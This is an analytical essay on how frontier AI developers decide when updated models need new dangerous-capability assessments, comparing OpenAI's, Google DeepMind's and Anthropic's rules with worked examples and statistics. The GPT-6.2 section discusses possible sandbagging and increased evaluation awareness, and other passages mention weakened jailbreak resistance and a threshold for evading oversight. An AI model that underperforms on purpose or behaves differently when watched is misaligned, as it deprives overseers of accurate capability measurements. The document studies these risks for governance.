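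The framework also seems to let OpenAI update a model family it already treats as High without new scrutiny, provided that a Safeguards Report covers that level and still fits, and that the update could not plausibly reach Critical. The two levels are far apart. In cybersecurity, for example, one way to reach High is to automate complete attacks on reasonably hardened targets. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems. An update could make a model much better at automating attacks on reasonably hardened targets without giving it a plausible chance of reaching Critical.

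OpenAI widens this exemption by sometimes treating a model as having reached High because it cannot rule that out. The model then gets stronger safeguards earlier, which is good, but later updates cannot trigger an assessment by reaching High, because the family is already treated as High.

A model already at Critical has no higher threshold to cross in that category, so the decision depends on whether the Safeguards Report still fits. An update can make the report out of date without adding any capability, because some of the protection comes from the model's own refusals. In one set of tests where users tried to get around the models' safety training, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cybersecurity requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. An update could lower that rate again. Anyone classifying an update to a High or Critical model should therefore look at its refusal scores as well as its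 capabilities.

OpenAI expects to reuse safeguards. It wrote in version 2 that most deployments may need few new ones, and its *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, from December 2025, describes the safety approach for GPT-5.2 as largely the same as for the two previous releases. Rebuilding sound protections for each release would waste effort, and OpenAI has promised to review its safeguards if it finds evidence that they are not working as expected.

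The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls version 2 clearly better than its predecessor, but points out that the sections on safeguards set no level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". If OpenAI never stated how much protection was enough at the first release, it is difficult to tell when a stronger model needs more than the existing safeguards provide.

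### The Frontier Governance Framework

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published a second document with its own rules on updates, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets its obligations under California's frontier AI law and the EU's Code of Practice. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

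The second framework has a much lower bar for harm, covering risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. It also covers harmful manipulation, which partly restores the persuasion category. However, OpenAI is still working out how to assess that risk and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand, so a more persuasive update is still unlikely to prompt a test before release.

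The rules on updates concern OpenAI's Model Report for European regulators. OpenAI will update it, after a new risk assessment, if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting a model's risks. It gives three examples:

- Further post-training materially changes the model's capabilities.
- The way people use the model, or its integration into OpenAI's systems, materially increases the risk.
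- A serious incident occurs.

This test can catch changes that the Preparedness Framework misses. A model that became much better at cyberattacks while staying within the High level would not have reached a new threshold, but its capabilities would have materially changed. OpenAI would then have to consider whether its case for accepting the risk still held.

OpenAI also says that it may from time to time run "lighter-touch" evaluations at suitable trigger points, such as the release of an updated model or a suspected change in a model's risks. It would use the results to help decide whether the model needs more safeguards or its Model Report needs an update. This is the closest OpenAI comes to a quick check on every update, and it would provide the measurement that version 2 assumes. But OpenAI says only that it "may" run these evaluations, and it does not specify the tests or the scores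 that would lead to a fuller assessment.

There is a backstop. Every six months, under a rule that comes from the Code of Practice, OpenAI decides whether to update the Model Report for its most capable frontier models. It will not consider an update necessary on any of these grounds:

- The model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update of the report.
- OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month.
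- The model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code.

OpenAI judges whether capabilities are unchanged by comparing the model with its state when the report was last updated, so several small changes count together even if each looked minor. Anthropic's old fixed baseline worked the same way.

OpenAI releases models so often that the exemption based on a forthcoming model is easier to meet than it looks. It released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and published the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, eight to eleven weeks later. At that pace, a more capable model is less than a month away roughly half the time. The exemption also depends on a planned release, which can slip. In August, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards. It has not said what happens to a postponed update of the report if the new model is late.

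### GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the company's new frontier model, which makes it a covered deployment even though its version number suggests a minor release. Sol's status is less obvious because OpenAI describes it as an efficient model for everyday work. OpenAI assessed both. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the results, which appear here beside those for GPT-5.6 Sol from July.

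| Category | GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | GPT-6.2 Sol, November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | High | Critical | Critical |
| Biological and chemical | High | High | High |
| AI self-improvement | Below High | Below High | High |

The everyday model kept the name Sol but crossed the most serious cybersecurity threshold in a little over four months. Classifying GPT-6.2 Sol by its name and its place in the product range would therefore have given the wrong result.

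GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model that OpenAI released externally at the High level for self-improvement. A model at that level helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what they had in 2024. Mowshowitz credited the company for admitting this.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) groups its main tests by threshold. The cybersecurity tests address only Critical, and the self-improvement tests address only High. The biology tests address both, although OpenAI had been treating its models as High for months. OpenAI therefore tested more than a literal reading of version 2 seems to require.

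Future updates to Astra will need different tests for self-improvement, because the next threshold is Critical. OpenAI would reach it either by building a superhuman research agent or by making generational improvements in a fifth of the time they took in 2024, about four weeks each, and sustaining that pace for several months. The second criterion measures the company's pace of research over many releases. No single update could meet it, so reviewing each release in isolation might never show that OpenAI had met it.

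Much of the biology testing went beyond the thresholds. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes three exploratory evaluations. For Bio-Probe, OpenAI collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics and asked the model how likely each experiment was to support a given hypothesis. Using unpublished results avoids contamination, because the model could not have seen the answers in training. EUREKA-Bench tests whether a model can invent new methods for prediction tasks in computational biology. Sequitur Research, an outside group, measured how much of a simulated laboratory workflow Astra could carry out independently. Such tests can reveal an unexpected advance that a saturated suite would miss, but they are hard to use for classification until OpenAI decides which scores are concerning.

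Mowshowitz is more doubtful about the scores themselves. He notes that the models did slightly worse than before on the High-level biology tests and made small progress on the Critical-level ones. The small drop could mean that the update left biological ability about where it was, but it could also be a result of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of knowing when it was being evaluated. Mowshowitz does not claim that the model sandbagged, and he doubts that it belongs at Critical in biology. But his worry matters for OpenAI's test, because a company cannot notice an unexpected increase in ability that a model hides. Under version 2, OpenAI responds to sandbagging by finding a way of testing that overcomes it or by assuming a conservative upper bound on the model's real ability.

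The release also showed why an update needs more than a capability check. OpenAI found that both models had become worse at resisting jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules, and adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse. According to Mowshowitz, this only partly fixed the problem. OpenAI would have had no reason to look for this weakness if it had considered only whether the new models could reach a higher capability threshold.

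OpenAI also examined smaller releases that autumn. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) is a separate card for an October update that kept the models' names, and it includes tests of jailbreak resistance and alignment. The *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) covers a specialised model for life-sciences research. It includes eight biology evaluations and sections on cybersecurity and self-improvement, and it lists restricting access to trusted users among the safeguards. A specialised model like this is a good candidate for full testing because its gains may be concentrated in one dangerous field.

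### The unfinished rewrite

OpenAI still used thresholds from April 2025 to classify GPT-6.2, although it had been rewriting the Preparedness Framework since August. Constantin reported that OpenAI thinks the framework, most of which dates from December 2023, no longer fits the systems it is building. OpenAI had not published a successor to version 2 by early December.

The delay matters most at the Critical level. In version 2, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. It also said it would halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified what safeguards would meet a Critical standard. Astra then reached Critical under version 2.

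OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, stopped certain frontier training for two weeks after the Hugging Face breach, and restarted its large training run on 28 August. On 1 September it set out safeguards against both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model, and judged them sufficient for release. OpenAI can fairly argue that these steps met the purpose of the rule. But it described the safeguards in an announcement about one model, so its framework still has no Critical standard to compare an update to Astra against.

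One of OpenAI's new controls, compulsory since the Hugging Face breach, is detailed monitoring of reinforcement learning on every model at least as capable as Sol. An update to such a model will almost certainly leave it at or above Sol's level, so the monitoring applies without anyone having to decide whether the change was significant.

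## Applying Google DeepMind's test for a material capability change

Google DeepMind reassesses an updated model only if the update made the model materially more capable and Google believes the gain could undermine its reasons for accepting the model's risks. This test comes from version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework*, published on 17 April 2026. Google DeepMind lists no later version and still cited the April text in a model card in August. Updates released before 17 April fall under an older rule.

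### From fixed intervals to judgement

In the first version of its framework, in May 2024, Google DeepMind (2024) aimed to evaluate its models at every sixfold rise in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Sixfold was the loosest of the three companies' early figures; Anthropic used fourfold and OpenAI twofold. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, a sixfold rise takes nearly ten months, and even at 81-fold a year it takes about five, so for a model in continuous post-training, the three-month limit would have come first.

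These figures may have applied to few releases, if any, because Google planned to have the framework's first version in operation by early 2025 and replaced it on 4 February 2025. In version 2.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind said it intended to evaluate its most powerful models "regularly", along with any that might show "an exceptional increase in capabilities" over earlier models. Because this version set no interval, outsiders could not tell when an evaluation was overdue. A series of ordinary improvements might also never have counted as exceptional.

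Google lowered that bar seven months later, in version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025). It would reassess a later version of a model if that version had meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance. Google explained that such a change might alter the model's risks or undermine the case for accepting them. In version 3.1, Google turned this explanation into a second condition.

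The practical difference is smaller than it sounds, because version 3.0 already let Google skip any step of an assessment if the earlier work was still appropriate. A more capable update entered the process, and Google then decided how much to repeat. Google can now decide beforehand not to start the process. Version 3.1 is stricter in another respect, because it removes the cut-off that ended the duty to reassess a model when Google retired it or deployed a more capable one.

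Google did not draw attention to the new condition. Its change log for version 3.1 mentions only "more detail on our risk management process". Google also added a short note about version 3.1 to its announcement of the previous version, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). The note mentions the extra detail and new lower thresholds, but not the change to the rule on updates.

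### New model or new version

Google carries out a critical capability assessment before it first deploys a new frontier model externally. It runs early warning evaluations, which test for particular dangerous abilities, and judges how close the model is to the company's thresholds. These thresholds now include Tracked Capability Levels, which sit below the Critical Capability Levels and concern significant but not severe harm. One covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and another covers a model's ability to understand its situation and evade basic oversight.

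A later version of the same model gets a fresh assessment only if it meets the two conditions. Google counts two checkpoints or versions as one model when their base capabilities come "primarily from the same foundational training run". This definition does not depend on product names or version numbers, so the names Argon, Carbon and Neon do not show whether Google counts those releases as three models or one.

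Google's faster and cheaper Flash series is an example. According to Google DeepMind's model cards, Google built Gemini 3.6 Flash on Gemini 3.5 Flash (*Gemini 3.6 Flash*, 2026) and Gemini 3.7 Flash on Gemini 3.6 Flash (*Gemini 3.7 Flash*, 2026). If all three come from one foundational run, only the first release from that run required an automatic assessment. The cards do not identify the run. However, Gemini 3.7 Flash has some knowledge up to March 2026, while in other areas its knowledge may stop at January 2025, as it does for the rest of the Gemini 3 family. That would fit an older foundation with newer material added in later training.

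The word "primarily" becomes harder to apply as developers do more post-training. A model might acquire most of its hacking ability through reinforcement learning long after the foundational run, and Google could still call it the same model because the definition refers to base capabilities. Distillation is also unclear, because the smaller model has its own training run but takes much of its skill from a larger one. The classification has limited consequences, however, because Google still has to apply the two-part test to a release it classifies as a new version.

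### An update that meets only one condition

Suppose Google has assessed a model and found it far below every threshold. Google then accepts the risk for the framework's standard reason, that the model lacks the abilities needed to contribute substantially to serious harm. Google now trains the model further on office work, and its score on a test of reading complex documents rises from 22% to 34%. (Gemini 3.7 Flash made the same gain over its predecessor on GDP.pdf.) This is a material increase in performance, so the first condition holds.

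Google then runs its automated tests for biology and cyberattacks, and the scores barely change. The model still lacks the dangerous abilities, so the reason for accepting the risk remains valid. The second condition is therefore not met, and Google does not have to repeat the critical capability assessment. Under version 3.0, the same update would have called for a further risk assessment, even if Google had reused most of the earlier one.

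This outcome is sensible, because weeks of expert testing for weapons knowledge would be wasted on a model that had become better at reading contracts. But it depends on the automated tests, and Google says only that it "may" run them. The company could instead decide from general reasoning that a gain in coding, for instance, does not affect the case for accepting the risk, even though coding and hacking skills are closely related.

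The opposite case is more worrying. If a model is just below a critical level, a small gain in biology could take it to that level, yet a small gain may not count as material. Google's glossary partly deals with this by giving reaching a critical level for the first time as an example of a material capability increase. However, evaluators would learn that the model had reached the level only by testing the dangerous ability, which is the optional part of the check. It is therefore safer to consider the second condition first when a model is close to a threshold.

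An update that weakens a model's refusals without adding any ability does not meet the first condition. A critical capability assessment would also be poorly suited to that problem because it measures what the model can do. Google may instead revise its estimate of the remaining risk after release, based on monitoring and incidents.

The second condition can also depend on events outside Google. Once a model has reached a misuse threshold, Google may consider whether other companies' public models are just as capable and have weaker safeguards. If so, it can argue that its own release adds little risk. The same update might need a reassessment one month but not the next if a competitor releases such a model in between.

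Version 3.1 uses the term "material capability increase" in two ways. In the main text, it means the gain itself, and Google then asks whether that gain undermines the case for accepting the risk. In the glossary, it covers only gains that could undermine that case. If Google states that an update involved no material capability increase, it could therefore mean that the model hardly improved, or that it improved a lot in ways Google considers harmless.

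### The check after post-training

Google uses material capability change assessments to find out whether a version meets the conditions. It typically runs them on various checkpoints when a post-training run finishes. Evaluators consider where the version came from, its size, the kinds of input and output it handles, and its scores on general benchmarks. For the second condition, Google may add lightweight versions of its early warning evaluations to confirm that the model remains below the thresholds.

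The baseline is the last checkpoint that went through a critical capability assessment, so a series of small releases cannot shift it, as was also true under Anthropic's old rules. This is a strength of the test.

Google does not set a numerical threshold for a "material" change, and the result depends on which benchmark the evaluators use. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 56 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite measure, against 52 for Gemini 3.6 Flash. On DeepSWE, a test of long software engineering tasks, it rose from 48.6% to 65.3%. On Terminal-bench 3.0, a test of general agent capabilities, it rose from 5.4% to 14.9%. Its score for reading charts without tools fell slightly. An evaluator could call the update modest based on the composite alone, or large based on DeepSWE and Terminal-bench.

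Because the check follows post-training, it can miss gains that come from new tools or longer working time. Google tries to cover this in the original assessment by testing the model with suitable software around it and plenty of computing time, to anticipate the systems that people will build. This works only as long as Google's forecast holds. If a much better agent product appears a few months later, the check itself won't prompt Google to reassess the model, although Google can run early warning evaluations more often when progress is fast.

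### Alert thresholds as a buffer

An alert threshold is a warning point that Google sets slightly below a critical level. It is meant to show that a model may reach that level before Google's next critical capability assessment. Google can base it on test results, expert judgement or other information. When a model reaches the threshold, Google studies how close the model is to the critical level and prepares a response plan, which usually involves stronger safeguards.

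The size of the buffer should depend on the time between assessments. In 2024 Google could design it around a sixfold rise in effective compute and three months of fine-tuning. Now Google reassesses when it decides that an update needs it, so there is no fixed gap for the buffer to cover. The reasoning can also become circular if Google skips an assessment because the last one found the model safely below the threshold, since the buffer was only meant to last until the next assessment. Google says it may adjust the thresholds if progress makes the buffer inadequate, but it does not say how large the buffer should be.

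Google can also move an alert threshold after a model reaches it. In version 3.0, if the model was still quite far from the critical level, Google might add further capability assessments. In version 3.1, it may update the threshold, provided the model's risks remain acceptable. There is a good argument for this, since the company learns very little from a warning that every new model sets off. But each time Google raises the threshold, it leaves less room for a later update.

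### The exemption for trusted testers

Google does not have to carry out a critical capability assessment before a low-risk external deployment, which means a small, private release to particular groups or organisations, such as a few trusted testers. A footnote requires the company's governance function to find the remaining risk acceptable even if the model has reached a threshold. Google therefore has to be satisfied that access is narrow enough even for a dangerous model, and cannot simply assume that an untested model is harmless.

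The exemption does not limit the number of testers or the length of the trial, which could matter for a release like Gemini 4 Carbon. Google presented the model on 28 October as its strongest, with state-of-the-art cybersecurity capabilities (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon*). It opened the model to developers, enterprises, scientists and consumers 13 days later (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). If only a small group had access during those 13 days, Google could have relied on the exemption.

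Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, an index with entries up to 5 November, includes a card for Gemini 4 Argon but no separate entry for Carbon. This is consistent with Google having used the exemption, but Google may instead have finished its assessment and held back the card until the general release.

### Which Gemini versions Google reassessed

Google has published much more safety information about some recent models than others, and the fullest documents accompany the first model of a generation. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) is devoted to the framework, and its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has around eighty pages on frontier safety, including independent testing for all three kinds of misuse. Google released a series of updates and specialised versions between those two models.

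| Release | What Google built it on | Frontier safety result |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | "Next iteration" in the Gemini 3 series | Alert threshold reached for cyberattacks, critical level not reached |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 2, July 2026 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | No frontier safety assessment in the card |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, August 2026 | Gemini 3.6 Flash | Two alert thresholds reached, no tracked or critical level reached |

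The description of Gemini 3.1 Pro comes from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026). The cyber result comes from ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a record kept by a service that tracks changes to companies' documents.

Gemini 3.7 Flash is the clearest example of a version that Google assessed afresh. Google calls it the next iteration in the family and refers readers to the previous model card for its architecture and training data, but Google DeepMind still evaluated it under the April 2026 framework and reported a result for every type of risk. The model reached the alert thresholds for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google released it with updated safeguards in both areas and promised a separate framework report.

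Google does not explain in the card why it did the assessment. The large agent gains could have met the first condition, but Google does not name the last assessed checkpoint or say whether it thought the second condition held. It may assess every main Flash release, which would be more cautious than its own rule. Google also does not explain in the Robotics-ER 2 card why it did no assessment. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) says that the risk analysis for an earlier robotics model remains relevant. Google may have decided that the update did not meet the test, or that the model was not on the frontier, which would make the check optional.

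One result for Gemini 3.7 Flash is hard to reconcile with the framework. Google ruled out the tracked level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, saying the model lacked the depth to complete the most important routes to harm. In the next row, it reported that some experts had obtained accurate, actionable information from the model for the whole route in both scenarios tested, which put the model at the alert threshold for the critical level.

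A model that reaches the alert threshold would normally have passed the tracked level already, since the tracked level is lower than the critical level and the alert threshold is only slightly below it. One possible explanation is that Google set this alert threshold unusually low. Another is that the experts had to steer the model to get certain details, which people with low to medium resources, the group both levels concern, might not manage. The next update will be difficult to classify unless readers know how the tracked level, alert threshold and critical level relate.

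### A GovAI researcher's review of version 3.1

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a GovAI researcher writing in a personal capacity, calls the new version a meaningful improvement. It praises the tracked levels, which address risks before they become severe, and the stronger security standard for models that reach misuse thresholds. It also finds the process easier to follow, including when and how Google reassesses new versions. The review tentatively welcomes Google keeping everything in one framework, while Anthropic and OpenAI have written separate documents to meet their legal obligations.

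The praise for clarity is fair with respect to the order of steps. Version 3.1 names the check, its inputs and its baseline, which is more than OpenAI specifies for incremental updates. But the review describes the check only as a test of whether a version has become more capable, and does not discuss the second condition. Google's procedure is now easier to follow, but a reader may still be unable to predict its result.

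The researcher wants a clearer line between significant and severe harm, which would help with the puzzling Gemini 3.7 Flash result. The review also calls the definition of the tracked level for stealth and situational awareness vague, and says it is unclear which tests would decide whether a model has reached it. Gemini 3.7 Flash could tell when it was in a test environment but could not get around the restrictions, and Google judged that it had not reached the level. It is hard to say how much more ability an update would need to change that judgment.

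The reviewer also finds the governance section thin and objects that Google involves outside experts only "as needed", without committing to a role for them. Google went further with Argon, but it can still leave outside testers out of the next assessment, and they have no guaranteed part in deciding whether an update needs a new assessment.

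## Running one series of small updates through the three tests

In this invented example, a company releases a model that a full safety assessment has just placed below every capability threshold. It then ships an update every six weeks, each with 1.6 times the effective compute of the one before. Over a year the gains compound to almost 59-fold, between the ninefold and 81-fold rates that Anthropic uses to illustrate normal and doubled progress. No real series would be this regular, but the regularity makes it easy to compare the companies' tests on the same facts.

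### Fixed and moving baselines

The first update has 1.6 times the effective compute of the last fully assessed model, the second has 2.56 times and the third has about 4.1 times, so the third update, in week 18, crosses Anthropic's former fourfold threshold. If the company instead compares each update with the previous release, the ratio is always 1.6 and no update crosses the threshold, even though the eighth update, in week 48, has 43 times the effective compute of the last fully assessed model.

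With a fixed baseline, the number of updates needed to reach a trigger is the logarithm of the trigger divided by the logarithm of the gain per update, rounded up. Here that is ln 4 / ln 1.6, or 2.95, so the third update crosses the trigger. A slightly smaller gain can delay the assessment by a whole update. If each update multiplied the total by 1.58 instead of 1.6, the third would reach only 3.94 times the baseline, and the company could ship it without a full assessment. The fourth would reach 6.2 times, so the first model to require a full assessment would be well past the fourfold trigger.

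Measured from the same starting model, the series would have passed OpenAI's 2023 threshold, a doubling, at the second update and Google's 2024 threshold, a sixfold increase, at the fourth. Four updates fit into six months, and four gains of 1.6 multiply to about 6.6, so the series would have passed Anthropic's fourfold threshold before reaching its six-month limit. The six-month limit would have come first only if each update had brought a gain of less than about 1.41 times.

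The US Food and Drug Administration deals with a similar problem in medical devices. A manufacturer can make many small changes to a device cleared under the agency's 510(k) process without a new submission. But each time, it is supposed to compare the device with the most recently cleared version and consider all the changes since then together.

To use a fixed baseline, the company has to keep the old model available and rerun it with current tools and prompts. Otherwise, some of the apparent gain may come from better testing rather than from the update.

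Drift matters only when the company is deciding whether to test. If it tests every update directly for the dangerous ability, it measures the model's total ability, so the choice of baseline makes no difference.

### Six updates under four sets of rules

The companies leave several terms undefined, so applying their rules requires some further invented assumptions:

- The company treats a fourfold gain as "significantly more capable" in Anthropic's sense and as a "material" increase in Google's.
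- It believes that the first dangerous threshold lies somewhere between 6 and 12 times the starting model's effective compute. The true figure, which it does not know, is 9.
- It regards each release as an incremental update, forecasts the gains correctly, and has no Safeguards Report for that threshold at the start.
- It publishes a system card with every update, analysing the relevant risks.

The last assumption matches real practice. According to Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), the company publishes a system card with each model release, so under version 3.4 of its policy the baseline can move with each release.

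| Update and week | Gain since start | Anthropic 2.2 | Anthropic 3.4 | OpenAI version 2 | Google 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Baseline* | | *Last fully assessed model* | *All models with a public risk analysis; here, the previous update* | *None; distance to the next threshold without a Safeguards Report* | *Last checkpoint given a critical capability assessment* |
| 1, week 6 | 1.6 | No further testing | No extra analysis | Not covered | No full assessment |
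| 2, week 12 | 2.6 | No further testing | No extra analysis | Not covered | No full assessment |
| 3, week 18 | 4.1 | Comprehensive assessment | No extra analysis | Not covered | No full assessment; gain is material but danger still distant |
| 4, week 24 | 6.6 | No further testing | No extra analysis | Covered; tests find it below High | Critical capability assessment; below threshold |
| 5, week 30 | 10.5 | No further testing | No extra analysis | Covered; tests find it High | No full assessment, unless optional tests show the threshold reached |
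| 6, week 36 | 16.8 | Comprehensive assessment | No extra analysis | Not covered if the new Safeguards Report fits | As for update 5 |

Under Anthropic's version 2.2, every third update gets a comprehensive assessment. Update 5 crosses the dangerous threshold between two assessments and could be on sale for six weeks before the next one. Two other provisions make this less likely. First, evaluators had to make a forecast when they assessed update 3. The next assessment was due at about 16 times the starting model's effective compute, above the whole range in which the company expected danger, so an honest forecast would probably have led it to strengthen its safeguards early. Second, if a model was only just below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until the stronger safeguards were in place.

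Under Anthropic's version 3.4, none of the six updates requires an off-cycle analysis. The regular Risk Reports still cover them, but with a delay. Suppose the company publishes one report at the start and the next in week 26, using the full 30 days that Anthropic allows between the coverage date and publication. The second report must cover updates 1 to 3 but can leave out update 4, which is two weeks old. If the third report appears in week 52, it must cover updates 4 to 7 but can leave out update 8, released in week 48. The public still gets test results in each model's system card, but may go months without an analysis of the total gain.

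Under version 3.4, a company that published less would be more likely to have to produce an extra analysis. If updates 1 and 2 had shipped without any public risk analysis, update 3 would be compared with the starting model and would be 4.1 times as far along. This is odd but has some logic, because readers would then have no recent analysis to rely on.

The OpenAI column depends on how the company labels the releases. If it called each one a frontier model, all six would be covered deployments and would go through automated tests. If it called them incremental updates, the first three would not be covered, because they have no plausible chance of reaching the threshold and show no unexpected gains.

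OpenAI's general rule covers update 5 because the model has a plausible chance of reaching High. But the company made the model by fine-tuning update 4, which tested below High, and OpenAI's footnote ordinarily exempts such models from additional safety measures. Applying the footnote alone could therefore exempt the update that crosses the threshold. The general rule should take priority, since the footnote describes only the ordinary case.

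Google could also miss the crossing, for a different reason. It compares update 5 with update 4, the last checkpoint that went through a full assessment, and finds a gain of only 1.6 times. It would detect the crossing only if it ran the lightweight danger tests, which are optional.

### How noise hides a small change

The table assumes that the company can measure each gain exactly. In practice, the company estimates the gain from scores on a limited number of tasks, and a different set of equally good tasks would give a different score.

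Suppose the old version solves 60% of a 200-task test and the new one solves 65%. The standard error, which measures how much a result typically varies by chance, is, for the difference between two independent scores:

√(0.60 × 0.40 / 200 + 0.65 × 0.35 / 200) ≈ 0.048, or 4.8 percentage points

The five-point rise is therefore about one standard error. If the two versions were equally able, the new one would still score at least five points higher about 15% of the time. A 95% confidence interval for the true change runs from a fall of about 4.5 points to a rise of about 14.5.

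Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a real change of a given size. With 200 tasks, a company that treats a change as real only if it is significant at the 5% level would detect a true five-point rise about 18% of the time. To raise the power to the conventional 80%, it would need this many tasks for each version:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.65 × 0.35) / 0.05² ≈ 1,470

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Halving the change roughly quadruples the number of tasks needed, because the change is squared in the denominator.

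This also gives a fixed baseline a statistical advantage. Suppose, as in the earlier illustration of effective compute, that scores rise by five points for each doubling. One update in the series would then raise scores by 3.4 points, and detecting that with 80% power takes about 3,200 tasks per version. The fourfold threshold corresponds to a ten-point rise, and detecting that takes only about 350 tasks per version. A company that compares each release with the previous one is therefore trying to measure the smallest change, which is the hardest to detect.

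Noise also blurs the fourfold line itself. If the company orders a full assessment whenever the measured rise since the starting model is at least ten points, its chance of doing so is:

| Update | True rise | Chance with 200 tasks | Chance with 1,470 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4 points | 9% | Under 0.1% |
| 2 | 6.8 points | 25% | 3% |
| 3 | 10.2 points | 51% | 54% |
| 4 | 13.6 points | 78% | 98% |

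Even with the larger test, update 3 has a roughly even chance of triggering an assessment, because its true gain is almost exactly at the threshold. The extra tasks make the company very unlikely to miss update 4, and they mostly prevent it from assessing updates 1 and 2 by mistake.

Companies can get more precision without writing thousands of new tasks by giving both versions the same tasks and counting where the outcome changed. Suppose that, of all the tasks in the test, 10% are solved only by the new version and 5% only by the old one. The net rise is still five points, but the standard error falls from 4.8 points to about 2.7, and reaching 80% power takes about 460 tasks instead of 1,470.

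Related tasks have the opposite effect. If the 200 tasks come from 20 software projects, ten from each, a model that understands one project may do well on all ten of its tasks. With a modest correlation of 0.2 between tasks from the same project, the test is only as informative as a test of about 70 independent tasks.

### Setting the burden of proof

Scientists usually assume no change until the evidence for one is strong, but that is a poor rule for exempting an update from reassessment. A company with a 200-task test could truthfully report "no significant increase" after most five-point gains, and a smaller test would make that result more likely.

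Alternatively, the company could exempt an update only if the evidence rules out a gain as large as the trigger, meaning that the 95% upper bound on the true rise is below ten points. With 200 tasks, an update would pass only if its measured rise were about two points or less, and update 1, which is truly small, would pass only about 39% of the time. With 1,470 tasks, the measured rise could be as high as seven points, and update 1 would pass about 98% of the time. The company would then have a reason to build better tests, since poor measurement would lead to unnecessary assessments.

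Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy assigned the burden of proof this way in the comprehensive assessment but not in the preliminary check. The preliminary check exempted a model if its measured gain was less than fourfold, however uncertain the measurement.

### Repeated tests and the choice of result

A company usually has several results to choose from, because it tests more than one ability, checkpoint or setting. If it runs ten independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. The standard correction divides the 5% among the ten tests. On a 200-task test, this would cut the chance of detecting a real five-point rise from 18% to about 4%. The correction suits a researcher who wants to avoid announcing false discoveries, but it is much less suitable for a safety check, where a false alarm leads to some extra testing and a missed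 rise may put a dangerous model on sale.

The rule for combining test results matters as much as the tests. Suppose a company runs two independent tests on update 4, each with a 78% chance of showing the ten-point rise. If it acts when either test shows the rise, it will catch the rise 95% of the time. If it acts only when both do, it will catch the rise about 60% of the time. Requiring the second test to confirm the first therefore makes the exemption easier to obtain.

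A slower expert study can have the same effect. If a company orders one only after an automated test raises an alarm, the study can correct false alarms but not misses. OpenAI can avoid this by ordering a Deep Dive without waiting for an alarm. Setting its indicative thresholds in advance also makes it harder to change them after seeing a score. But the final determination depends on a holistic judgement of the evidence, so a company could still explain away an inconvenient result.

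Picking the best-scoring version causes a less obvious error. If a company runs five equally capable checkpoints, each on its own set of 200 tasks, the highest score will on average be about four points above the true ability. If the company releases that checkpoint and keeps its score as the baseline, the next update will look about four points weaker than it is. One update in this series adds only 3.4 points, so the error could hide the whole gain. Retesting the chosen checkpoint on new tasks removes the problem.

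### A new tool with the same weights

Suppose that between updates 2 and 3 the company leaves the model's weights unchanged but connects it to a program that scans and operates other computers. Only OpenAI's rules address this directly, because they can treat a significant new feature as a covered deployment. Under Anthropic's version 2.2, the tool would have counted towards the six-month limit but would not have triggered an immediate reassessment unless the officer stepped in. Version 3.4 ties off-cycle analysis to the public deployment of a more capable model, so it is doubtful that a tool would qualify. Google's usual check would not run, because there has been no post-training.

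### Where the tests disagree

The three tests differ most on update 3. Anthropic's old test measured how much the model had improved since its last full assessment, whereas OpenAI's depends on how far the model still is from the danger zone. Google requires both a large gain and a threat to its reasons for accepting the risk. On the invented figures, evaluators following Anthropic's old rule would spend about a month assessing a model at 4.1 when the danger starts at 9. OpenAI and Google would wait until update 4, which is a better use of evaluators' time if the company's estimate of the danger zone is right.

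That estimate may well be wrong. If the company believes the threshold lies between 20 and 40 times the starting model's effective compute, but it is really at 9, the first update covered by OpenAI's general rule is the seventh, in week 42, twelve weeks after the model crossed the threshold. Anthropic's old trigger still requires an assessment of update 6, in week 36, because it does not depend on knowing where the threshold is. The Hugging Face breach that Constantin reported shows that a company's confidence in its own forecasts is a weak reason to prefer OpenAI's rule.

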